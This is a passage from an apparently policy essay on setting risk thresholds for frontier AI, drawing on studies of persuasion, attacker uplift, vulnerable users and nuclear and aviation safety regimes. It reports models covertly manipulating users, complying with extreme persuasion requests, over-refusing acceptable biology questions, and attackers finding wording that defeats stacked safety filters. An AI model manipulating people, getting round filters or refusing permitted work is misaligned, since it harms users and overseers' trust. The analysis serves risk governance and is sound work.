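One argument for a threshold is that models can persuade at scale. Skilled persuaders are scarce, and each can hold only a few conversations at a time. A model removes that limit, so even a small effect per person could add up to a large one. Velez and colleagues found only a modest covert effect, but they note that an effect of that size could matter in a close election. Waiting for evidence of harm is risky because a government may take office before anyone detects the manipulation. A required test before release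 would at least give the company and outsiders a warning.

Another argument is that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Someone who tries to frighten a patient out of sound treatment has acted badly whether or not the patient listens. A company that accepts this argument can set a limit on manipulation without first counting how many votes it changes.

Supporters of usage rules and monitoring can reply that a persuasive model is dangerous only in certain uses. The ability to change someone's mind with relevant facts also makes a model useful for teaching or correcting conspiracy theories. Restricting every highly persuasive model would lose these benefits, whereas a rule can forbid impersonation or deceptive campaigning and still allow other uses. Monitoring can also measure how many people a campaign reaches, which a laboratory test cannot.

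Some evidence suggests that a company can restrain its models without a persuasion threshold. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models complied with almost none of the requests on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request, even without a jailbreak. Google had a manipulation threshold but had found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it.

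Rules also have gaps. A company cannot monitor people who run downloaded weights on their own computers, and a rule for customers does not stop the company itself from manipulating users. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly give chatbots the same prompts and check whether the answers become more political. Users may also notice manipulation. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although the differences were small and their use during the study was not detectably lower.

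A limit on conduct would combine parts of both approaches. Before release, a company could test how often a model uses manipulative techniques, including when a customer instructs it to, and require changes if the rate is too high. Akbulut and colleagues already count eight such techniques, among them appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. This limit would need no estimate of background risk and would not penalise a model for making accurate arguments. But Akbulut and colleagues also found that models using these techniques more often are not consistently better at changing minds. If most of an AI's influence comes from the number of claims it makes, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, a limit on manipulative techniques would leave much of that influence intact.

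## Should thresholds differ with who is using the model?

Background risk differs between people as well as between domains, so a threshold could also vary with the user. Whoever sets it would then have to consider both the skill of people who want to hurt others and the vulnerability of people who may be harmed themselves.

### Novices and experts

A novice's chance of carrying out a difficult attack starts near zero, so a model can multiply it many times over and still add very little. An expert's chance starts much higher, which limits the multiple but leaves room for a large absolute increase. The figures in this table are invented and based on the assumption that one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack.

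| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 300 million | 200,000 |
| Would-be attackers | 300 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.001% | 10% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.01% | 20% |
| Relative uplift | 10 times | 2 times |
| Absolute increase per attempt | 0.009 points | 10 points |
| Expected extra successes if each attacker tries once | 0.027 | 0.020 |

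A threshold set at a twofold improvement would trigger for both groups, while one set at a one-percentage-point improvement would trigger only for experts. Yet the two groups add roughly the same number of successful attacks.

Past cases are one reason to watch experts first. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had people with graduate degrees running its biological programme. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Another reason is that experts will probably benefit from a new ability before novices do, because they know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer. If a company waits until novices succeed in a trial, experts may already have had the same help for a year or more.

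The main reply is that there are far more novices. In the table they outnumber experts by 1,500 to one, so an expert would have to gain 1,500 times as much per attempt for the two groups to add equal numbers of successes. In the table's invented figures, experts gain about 1,100 times as much, so novices add slightly more successes. But this assumes that both groups are equally willing to attack, and nobody has good data on that. If two experts in a million were willing instead of one, experts would add more successes than novices. Even with equal willingness, experts would add more harm if their attacks killed twice as many people as novices' attacks.

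The most worrying users may be those who have all but one of the necessary skills. Suppose an attack has three stages, which a trained biologist would complete 90, 1 and 90 percent of the time and a novice 5, 1 and 5 percent of the time. If a model raises the chance of completing the middle stage to 50 percent for both, each becomes 50 times as likely to succeed. The biologist's overall chance rises from 0.8 to 40 percent, while the novice's rises from 0.0025 to 0.125 percent. A trial that recruited only novices would correctly measure the 50-fold increase but miss the roughly 40-point rise in the biologist's chance of success.

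Uplift is harder to measure among experts because their experience varies, from a researcher with three years in the laboratory to a professor with twenty. A study could address this by comparing each expert with themselves. Each would do one task with only the internet and a similar task with both the internet and a model, and half would start with the model. This controls for differences between people, but the two tasks must be equally difficult, and what a person learns from the first may help with the second.

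### Attacker tiers

Risk modellers deal with these differences by sorting attackers into tiers and estimating the harm from each. Anterola and colleagues use four tiers in biology and match them to the companies' thresholds.

| Tier | Attacker | Matching thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novice with a basic science education | The lower thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's main threshold |
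| 2 | Semi-skilled person, with about a master's degree | The upper end of the lower thresholds |
| 3 | Expert team with doctorates and a laboratory | The upper thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 | State weapons programme | None |

Companies already use different thresholds for different attackers, at least in biology. They describe a separate level of ability for each kind of attacker, without needing to know which kind is using the model. Grouping attackers into tiers also helps in assessing attacks whose stages depend on one another. Anterola and colleagues' biology framework estimates each stage's chance of success separately for each tier, while their cyber model does not.

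The cyber model has five tiers of attackers, from low-skilled criminals who attack in large numbers up to states. The two lowest tiers account for about 73 percent of the harm AI adds in the model, so a threshold aimed only at expert hackers would miss most of it. That share depends on the same illustrative inputs as the model's other figures.

Unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta, some companies specify the attacker in their cyber thresholds. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Amazon's framework refers to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, becoming able to find valuable new software flaws. Microsoft has one level for low- to medium-skilled attackers and a higher one for both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts. At Magic, which develops AI for programming, a model crosses the threshold if it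 makes finding new flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert, or if it gives a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

Tiers based on human skill may not stay useful for long. The same paper describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The two attackers differed greatly in skill, but AI did much of the technical work for both. As models do more of this work, an attacker's money, patience and choice of target may predict the harm better than the attacker's training does.

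### The same answer for different people

Most people who use a model don't want to hurt anyone, but its answers could hurt some of them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety rating depends on knowing who asked. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge then rated every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for the person in each profile.

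Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability clients, so the generic rating was slightly too cautious for them. For medium-vulnerability clients, the score stayed about the same on financial questions and fell by about a point on health questions. For high-vulnerability clients, it fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

The pattern held for all three models and both subjects, but the evidence is preliminary. The judge was a language model, OpenAI's o3, and Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check its ratings against human experts' ratings. Mentioning a client's debts and loneliness may lower the judge's score just because such details seem relevant. The ratings also measure how dangerous an answer looks, so a fall from 5 to 3 cannot be converted into a number of injuries or an amount of lost savings.

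Users might protect themselves by explaining their situation. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal facts to each question. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and another used the facts that regular users of language models said they would be most likely to mention. Neither version fully closed the gap. A company that relies on users to volunteer the right information will therefore still give some of them unsuitable advice.

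Rules most often single out users by age. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, includes a separate safety test for users under 18. These measures apply whenever a minor uses the product, regardless of how capable the model is, so they differ from capability thresholds.

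Fraud against older people is a different problem, because the victim is often not the one using the model. A scammer may use it to write convincing messages to a pensioner who has never opened a chatbot. Extra protection for older users would not help that pensioner. The company would have to stop the scammer, so this is a question of misuse, even though the harm depends on how vulnerable the victim is.

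### What a count of distressed users shows

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company published estimates of how many of its users show signs of a crisis.

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

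In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people.

That is a very large number of people in danger, but it does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them. Some people would have been in crisis that week whether or not they used a chatbot, and OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society. Evidence of harm would require a background rate, which OpenAI does not give, for people of similar age, health and circumstances who did not use ChatGPT over the same period.

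If 0.15 percent of comparable non-users showed the same signs in a week, the users' figure would give no reason to think that ChatGPT had made things worse. If the non-users' rate were 0.10 percent, 50 more people per 100,000 would show signs among users, but that could be because people in distress are more likely to turn to a chatbot. Even a lower rate among users would not prove that the product is safe, since the product might help many people and badly harm a few.

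These rates are also hard to measure. People tell a chatbot things they may not tell a survey, so the two methods could give different rates for the same people. When a condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the count. Suppose 500 of every million users are in crisis, and a detector recognises 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,450 people, nearly three times the true number, and about 1,000 of them would not be in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

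The count is still useful because it indicates how many people a poor answer could badly affect. OpenAI estimates that its update cut the share of answers that fell short of its own standards by 65 to 80 percent. This suggests that the model's answers have improved, but it doesn't measure what happened to users. The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so whether an answer is good is partly a matter of opinion.

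Courts may have to decide the narrower question of whether one person's conversations with a model contributed to that person's death, which they can do by examining the conversations. A population rate cannot establish this, because a model could clearly have harmed one user without raising the overall rate. OpenAI reports that a court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

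### Small groups and large ones

Suppose researchers established that a model raises the rate of some harm by 10 percent in every group. If the rate without the model were 10 cases per 100,000 people in one group and 1,000 per 100,000 in another, the model would add 1 case per 100,000 people in the first group and 100 in the second.

| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Background cases per 100,000 people a year | 10 | 1,000 |
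| Added cases per 100,000 | 1 | 100 |
| People in the group | 200 million | 1 million |
| Added cases in total | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Each person in the higher-risk group bears 100 times as much added risk, but the lower-risk group is 200 times as large, so it has twice as many added cases. The lower-risk group has more added cases than the higher-risk group whenever it is more than 100 times as large. Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox.

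A company that protected only the higher-risk group could prevent a third of the added cases by changing the product for half a percent of users. It would not prevent the other 2,000 cases, which would be much harder to detect. By the sample-size formula for uplift trials, researchers would need about 16 million people in each arm of an experiment to detect a 10 percent rise in the lower-risk group, but only about 160,000 in the higher-risk group. A company that looked for harm only among typical users might find none simply because its study was too small.

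The total also depends on how many people use the model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts harms of this kind with deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, a second model with the same weakness may add little risk. Bad health advice is different because a second model can expose more people to it. If two companies' chatbots each give unsafe advice to 50 million separate users, twice as many people are exposed as when only one does.

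This weakens the argument that a company can safely lower its safeguards to match a competitor's. It also exposes a gap in capability thresholds, since a model has the same abilities whether it has a million users or 100 million. For harms to users, a company might need a second trigger that requires more testing as the number of users grows.

### Three meanings of fair treatment

Treating users fairly when setting thresholds could mean at least three things. A company could apply the same trigger to everyone, limit added risk to the same amount for everyone, or make sure everyone ends up at the same final risk. The table applies each rule to the two groups above, with limits chosen for illustration.

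| Rule | Lower-risk group, starting at 10 per 100,000 | Higher-risk group, starting at 1,000 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same trigger: safeguards once risk rises by 10% | May rise to 11 | May rise to 1,100 |
| Same added risk: no more than 5 extra cases per 100,000 | May rise to 15 | May rise to 1,005 |
| Same final risk: 500 cases per 100,000 | May rise to 500 | Must fall to 500 |

When two groups have different background risks, no company can keep the proportional rise, the added risk and the final risk all equal between them. If b is a group's background risk and u is the proportional rise, the added risk is b × u and the final risk is b × (1 + u). When b differs, the same u above zero gives the groups different added risks, and the same added risk gives them different final risks.

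Using the same trigger for everyone is the easiest rule to apply because the company does not have to know who its users are, but it lets the company add 100 times as much risk to the people who are already worst off. Requiring equal final risk has a worse flaw: it would let the company make safe users 50 times less safe, and it would hold the company responsible for misfortunes that predate its product.

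Equal added risk seems the most defensible of the three, since it limits what the company itself does to each person. Some industrial regulators go further and set stricter limits near schools and hospitals. But a limit on added risk should count the harm a model prevents as well as the harm it causes. If a chatbot leads to 100 extra cases in the higher-risk group but prevents 150 by persuading people to seek help, denying that group access would result in 50 more cases. People with nobody else to talk to may face the greatest danger from a chatbot and also benefit the most from it.

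### Access by user group

The most developed examples of treating users differently are in biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 542 questions that specialists with doctorates wrote and sorted into three tiers, each with its own recommended access rule.

| Tier | Examples | Questions | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens, evading checks on DNA orders | 249 | Nobody in general use; specially vetted biosecurity researchers for testing |
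| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | Detailed general methods for engineering viruses | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, and basic or widely known facts about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

Each tier combines a kind of question with a kind of user. A student and a verified virologist would get the same help with ordinary biology, but only the virologist would get detailed help with engineering viruses. Neither would get help evading checks on DNA orders, because legitimate research rarely requires it and the possible harm is catastrophic.

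OpenAI varies access to a whole model instead. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life sciences research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the company trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although the model should still refuse clearly malicious ones. To get access, an organisation must show that it does legitimate research with a public benefit, has proper oversight and can keep the model secure. OpenAI verifies businesses, watches for misuse and can withdraw access, but it does not automatically block unsafe answers as the model produces them.

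OpenAI rates both this model and the public GPT-5.5 as High in biology. The threshold is therefore the same for scientists and the public, and only the safeguards differ. An advantage of a shared threshold is that outsiders can compare the two models on one scale.

Vetting reduces the share of users who might want to cause harm, but not what a malicious expert could do once given access. The anthrax case suggests that such a person may work at a respectable institution. OpenAI requires customers to guard against misuse by their own staff, but the public cannot easily check how well customers do this.

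### Privacy, mistakes and unequal access

Treating users differently requires information about them, and much of it is sensitive. The profiles in the study by Kempermann and colleagues contained 14 personal factors, far more than most people would put in a question. OpenAI already uses context from across conversations to recognise signs that someone may harm themselves or others, and may extend this approach to biology and cyber. A record that helps a company protect a suicidal user could embarrass that person if it leaked. People who know that a chatbot checks for signs of illness may also hide them, making the protection less effective.

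Even a good age classifier will make some mistakes. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are minors, and that the classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of them but misclassifies 5 percent of adults as minors. It would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. A third of the restricted users would be adults. Asking those adults for identity documents would correct many of the errors but would require collecting more private data.

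In biology, misclassification can obstruct ordinary science. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on 29 October, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3 percent of the questions that everyone should be able to ask. A week later it answered 56.7 percent and still refused almost all of the high-risk ones. Anthropic had evidently reduced wrongful refusals without much loss of protection, but the model still refused more than four in ten acceptable questions. Grok 4.7 answered nearly all the acceptable questions, but the share of risky ones it refused fell from 88.5 to about 80 percent in roughly a month. Because people can switch between models, inconsistent rules may inconvenience honest users more than determined attackers.

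Granting access by group can also favour people who already have advantages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply to use GPT-Rosalind since September. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic laboratories in October, but *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes this access as open to laboratories at American universities. An independent scientist, or a small laboratory in a poor country, may have an equally good reason to use the model but no institution that can satisfy the checks. If a disease outbreak began near that laboratory, the people best placed to study it might have only the public version.

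Companies could avoid most of these problems by making the standard product safe enough for vulnerable users and offering a less restricted version to people who prove they need it. This would protect someone in crisis even if no classifier had flagged them, and companies would collect personal information only from people who want the riskier version. But users who are not vulnerable would have to accept more cautious answers or go through the checks. That burden is reasonable for help with engineering a virus, which few people need, but much harder to justify for health advice, which hundreds of millions of people want and many cannot easily get from a doctor.

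## How do older safety regimes set limits against background risk?

Long before AI companies wrote their first thresholds, regulators of nuclear power, railways and aircraft had to decide how much risk a technology may add. Some tied the limit to the risk people already faced, while others chose a fixed number. Many also require operators to keep reducing risk below the limit until the next improvement would cost too much.

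### Limits tied to existing dangers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of its risk from all other causes. In the 1980s, accidents killed roughly 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year and cancer roughly 2 in every 1,000. The goals therefore allowed a plant to add a yearly risk of about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

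According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the commissioners considered 0.1 percent low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it. But they did not regard every higher risk as significant. Many in the industry had wanted 1 percent.

Another of the goals is that the total risk to society from nuclear power should be comparable to or less than the risk of generating electricity in other ways. In a 1980 draft, the NRC's advisory committee used such a comparison to propose a numerical limit. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. For a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity, it proposed a limit of 10 cancer deaths, the bottom of that range, and a target of fewer than two.

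European railway engineers use a rule called minimum endogenous mortality, which is described in the railway standard EN 50126. "Endogenous" deaths are those caused by technology, such as traffic and machinery, rather than disease. Engineers start with the age group at lowest risk of such a death, children aged 5 to 15 in developed countries, and put that risk at 2 in 10,000 a year. They then assume that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, and allow a new system a twentieth of that risk, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

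The French rule requires a new transport system as a whole to be at least as safe as existing ones. If the best comparable metro line has 4 deaths per 100 million journeys, a new driverless line may have at most 4. It could have more accidents at the doors if a reduction in collisions offset them. Because the rule limits a rate, a new line that carried twice as many passengers could have twice as many deaths and still comply. Williams and colleagues cite a description of the rule that compares new systems with the state of the art. Under that description, a railway could not justify a dangerous design by pointing to a careless competitor, whereas some AI policies allow this justification.

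### Fixed numbers

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to Koessler and colleagues. At that rate, a given failure of this kind would occur about once a century in a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year.

The limit on catastrophic system failures in large aircraft does not change with the background risk, but it was originally based on that risk. According to regulators' guidance, past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure and divided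 the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Among 10,000 people, the higher risk would mean an average of one death a year, and the lower risk one a century. Koessler and colleagues note that some regulators chose their limits by looking at risks people already accept, such as driving. The difference from the NRC's approach is therefore that a fixed limit uses background risk only once, when regulators choose it, and stays the same until they revise it.

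Regulators agree much more about the risk to one person than about disasters. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, however, the yearly chance they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Frontier AI thresholds mostly concern disasters, for which older industries have no common limit that AI could adopt.

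Part of the disagreement is about whether one large accident is worse than many small ones that kill as many people in total. The NRC's advisers thought it was slightly worse, and proposed a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient is an exponent, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents that killed one person each would count as 1,000. Such a rule would give a pandemic more weight than many small attacks that killed as many people in total.

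Some limits also depend on who is nearby. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places with particularly vulnerable people, such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A chatbot company cannot find its vulnerable users as easily as an inspector can find these places on a map.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed limit gives operators no reason to improve safety once they have met it. The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) gives them a reason to continue. Koessler and colleagues describe a common arrangement with two risk thresholds. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper threshold. If the risk is between the two, the activity may go ahead only if the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

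*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so? The operator may stop only when the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test goes back to a 1949 court case against Britain's National Coal Board.

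Suppose a new cooling system would cost £3 million and prevent expected harm worth £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") might still require it, because a cost of three times the benefit may not count as grossly disproportionate. If the system cost £100 million, the operator could almost certainly refuse to install it. Applying ALARP is mainly a matter of judgement, and the law sets no ratio at which a cost becomes excessive. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds rich and poor companies to the same standard, so an operator can't justify refusing by saying it lacks the money.

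The NRC tried a more precise version when it drafted its safety goals. It proposed comparing an improvement's cost with a benchmark of $1,000 per person-rem averted (a person-rem is one rem of radiation dose to one person). A $5 million improvement that spared the public 2,000 person-rem would cost $2,500 per person-rem and fail the test. In 1983, the NRC restricted the test to plants that did not meet the goals, so a plant that met them needed no further improvement under the test. A British operator would still have to ask what more it could do. The NRC left the test out of its 1986 policy statement.

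Both countries are now reconsidering the principle. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, reports that a British taskforce thinks ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet" that forces risk ever lower for negligible benefit. The law firm Burges Salmon says a court had already criticised the "gross disproportion" test as an unjustified addition to the wording of the law. The taskforce wants to ask only whether a measure is proportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), UK ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and said they hoped to finish by the end of the year.

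The United States may drop its radiation version of the principle. For 50 years, nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" as well as below fixed limits. Operators must therefore keep reducing doses even after they have met the limits (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). McDermott reported in July 2026 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had proposed to remove this requirement and keep the limits (*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The NRC's chairman said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard. Critics can reply that doses might rise towards the limits. The NRC is relying on its remaining standards and industry practice to prevent this.

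The same trade-off exists in AI. A company that only has to keep its models below a capability threshold knows exactly what is required, but it gains nothing under the rule by improving the safety of a model just below the threshold.

### More danger, more permitted harm

If a rule limits harm to a share s of each domain's background risk b, the permitted harm is s × b. This has the perverse result that the most dangerous domains get the largest allowance. The table applies the NRC's 0.1 percent to the rough estimates for cyber and biology.

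| Source of harm | Rough background per year | Added harm allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday cybercrime | $500 billion | $500 million |
| Epidemics caused by people | $2.5 billion | $2.5 million |
| Data-damaging worms | $1.1 billion | $1.1 million |
| Week-long blackout for 100 million people | $0.5 billion | $0.5 million |

If the allowance for added harm were proportional to background harm, an AI model could add 200 times as much harm through everyday cybercrime as through epidemics. Yet stealing a dollar from a pensioner does just as much damage when criminals have already stolen billions from other people. The allowance would also wrongly change when the companies' models had not. AI companies could add twice as much harm if criminal gangs doubled the amount of cybercrime, and the allowance would shrink again if better software then halved it.

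A twofold threshold has the same flaw. The flaw is harder to see when the threshold applies to test scores or success rates, because nobody has to state how much harm a doubling would permit.

The older regimes mostly choose a background that does not give more dangerous settings a larger risk allowance. The NRC compares the risk from reactors with the risk from all the accidents to which Americans are generally exposed, so a reactor beside a dangerous chemical works is not allowed to add more risk. The European rail calculation uses the death rate of the safest age group, so a high death rate among motorcyclists does not raise the number of passenger deaths allowed on a railway. A similar rule for AI could compare every domain with one figure, such as all accidental deaths, and would then allow the same number of added deaths from biology as from cyberattacks.

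Even a limit based on a common background risk can loosen when that risk rises. If drug overdoses increased accidental deaths in the United States by half, a limit of 0.1 percent of the total would also rise by half. A regulator that updated the calculation would then allow more risk from reactors because of a drug crisis. The French rule has a related weakness, because a country whose existing railways are all dangerous may accept a dangerous new one.

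Comparing a limit with a large background risk can mislead, even when the limit is a fixed number. The UK government calls ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for public radiation doses overly conservative, because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The target is less than 1 percent of that average. But under the standard model of radiation risk, which the government says it will keep, each extra unit of dose adds the same risk of cancer however much a person already receives. So whether reducing the added dose is worth the money depends on how many cancers that would prevent and what it would cost.

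### What carries over to AI

Aircraft designers can test a part for thousands of hours and count how often it fails. Nuclear engineers have seen few serious accidents, but they can estimate the chance of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other equipment. AI companies have no comparable data on the misuse of their models.

This difference matters less than it may seem. Until a 1975 study, American regulators had no method for calculating the risk from a reactor and relied on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. When they later adopted numerical goals, they acknowledged large uncertainties and treated the numbers as one consideration among several. Their advisers recommended using the goals to judge whether the regulations were strict enough, not to make decisions about individual plants. AI regulators could use an uncertain risk limit in the same way.

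Deliberate attacks are a more serious obstacle. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. So the regime that looks most like a model for AI thresholds excluded the kind of harm most of those thresholds cover.

Attackers also undermine the engineering practice of combining independent safeguards to reach very low failure probabilities. If an aircraft has two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. An AI company might similarly use two filters that each miss one harmful request in 1,000, and hope that only one in a million gets past both. But an attacker will look for wording that defeats both filters, and can reuse or share it once it works.

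A limit also needs a unit of activity. Nuclear limits apply to a year of operation and to people near a particular plant, while aviation limits apply to an hour of flight. An AI model has no obvious equivalent. If a company limited each user's risk of death to 1 in a million a year, a chatbot with 800 million users could cause 800 deaths a year. If it allowed one catastrophe per billion requests, a service that answered a billion requests a day could cause one every day. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI risk limits may need to cover harm anywhere in the world. They note that a 12-month period is convenient for companies but could exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

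AI regulators also cannot easily copy an acceptable level of risk from another industry. Maritime regulators did this by calculating aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery that a model helped to make. It would also be a poor measure of whether the people who bear the risk receive the benefits.

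The nuclear regime's method of connecting a limit on harm to things engineers can check is easier to transfer. In 1987, the NRC's advisers arranged the goals in levels. They put a limit of one large release of radioactive material per million reactor-years below the 0.1 percent limits on deaths, and targets for the reactor itself below that. Those targets were a core melt less than once in 10,000 reactor-years and less than a one-in-ten chance that a melt would lead to a large release. This approach resembles the proposal by Koessler and colleagues to derive capability thresholds from a limit on risk. The nuclear example also shows that the levels can be inconsistent. Multiplied together, the two reactor targets allow a large release once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the level above permits.

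ALARP's two questions can also apply to AI, and a company can begin to answer them without knowing the background risk. It could list the further safeguards it might add to a model and explain why it rejected each one. But to judge whether a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate, it still needs some estimate of how much harm the safeguard would prevent. In familiar situations, British inspectors often avoid this calculation by checking whether the operator follows established good practice. ONR warns that good practice is less helpful in novel circumstances, where it is usually only the starting point for a more detailed justification. Frontier AI companies nearly always face novel circumstances, because each new model may have abilities for which no good practice has been established.

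## How could thresholds take background risk into account, and should they?

A threshold can reflect background risk only if somebody estimates how much harm a model would add. The main proposals differ in how often anyone would have to make that estimate and how much would depend on it.

### Working back from a limit on harm

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator make the estimate once, when it derives capability thresholds from a limit on harm. After that, the company would mainly test its models for those capabilities, so it wouldn't need a new estimate before every release.

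Suppose the limit is $1 billion of added harm a year in each domain. If everyday cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and human-caused epidemics cost an expected $2.5 billion, a model would reach the limit by raising cybercrime by 0.2 percent or epidemic risk by 40 percent. The cyber threshold would have to describe an ability that helps criminals very slightly, while the biology threshold could describe a much more powerful one. A threshold set at a doubling of risk would be too lax in both domains, since doubling would add $2.5 billion of expected harm a year in biology and $500 billion in cyber.

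The biology figure depends heavily on the median forecast of epidemics, and forecasts of the annual chance range from 0.005 percent or less to 1 percent or more. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the same $1 billion limit would let the risk grow 25-fold from a current annual chance of 0.005 percent, but by only 12 percent from 1 percent.

Koessler and colleagues accept that the estimates are poor, so they would let a risk limit inform the capability thresholds without dictating them. A company could keep a threshold that looked too lax if the ability brought large benefits, or if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is realistic, but it also lets the company dismiss estimates it finds inconvenient. As a partial remedy, they suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different people assess different stages of an attack so that nobody can steer the overall estimate.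 Exceeding the risk limit might also trigger a notice to the board or the regulator, or further testing, even if the model had passed every capability test.

### A common measure of harm with separate triggers

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that apply to every company, which they call floors. A company could set a stricter threshold but not a looser one. They use expected harm to compare the companies' existing wording, then propose a separate trigger for each domain.

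In cyber, a model would need extra safeguards once it could complete all of AISI's 32-step simulated attack at least some of the time. Each attempt would be limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues chose "some of the time" over a figure such as 5 percent because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and a change from never to sometimes is hard to dispute. Fixing the token limit matters because models get further with more tokens, and the researchers who ran the tests saw no sign of this levelling off. A model that always fails at 100 million tokens might succeed for an attacker who can pay for more.

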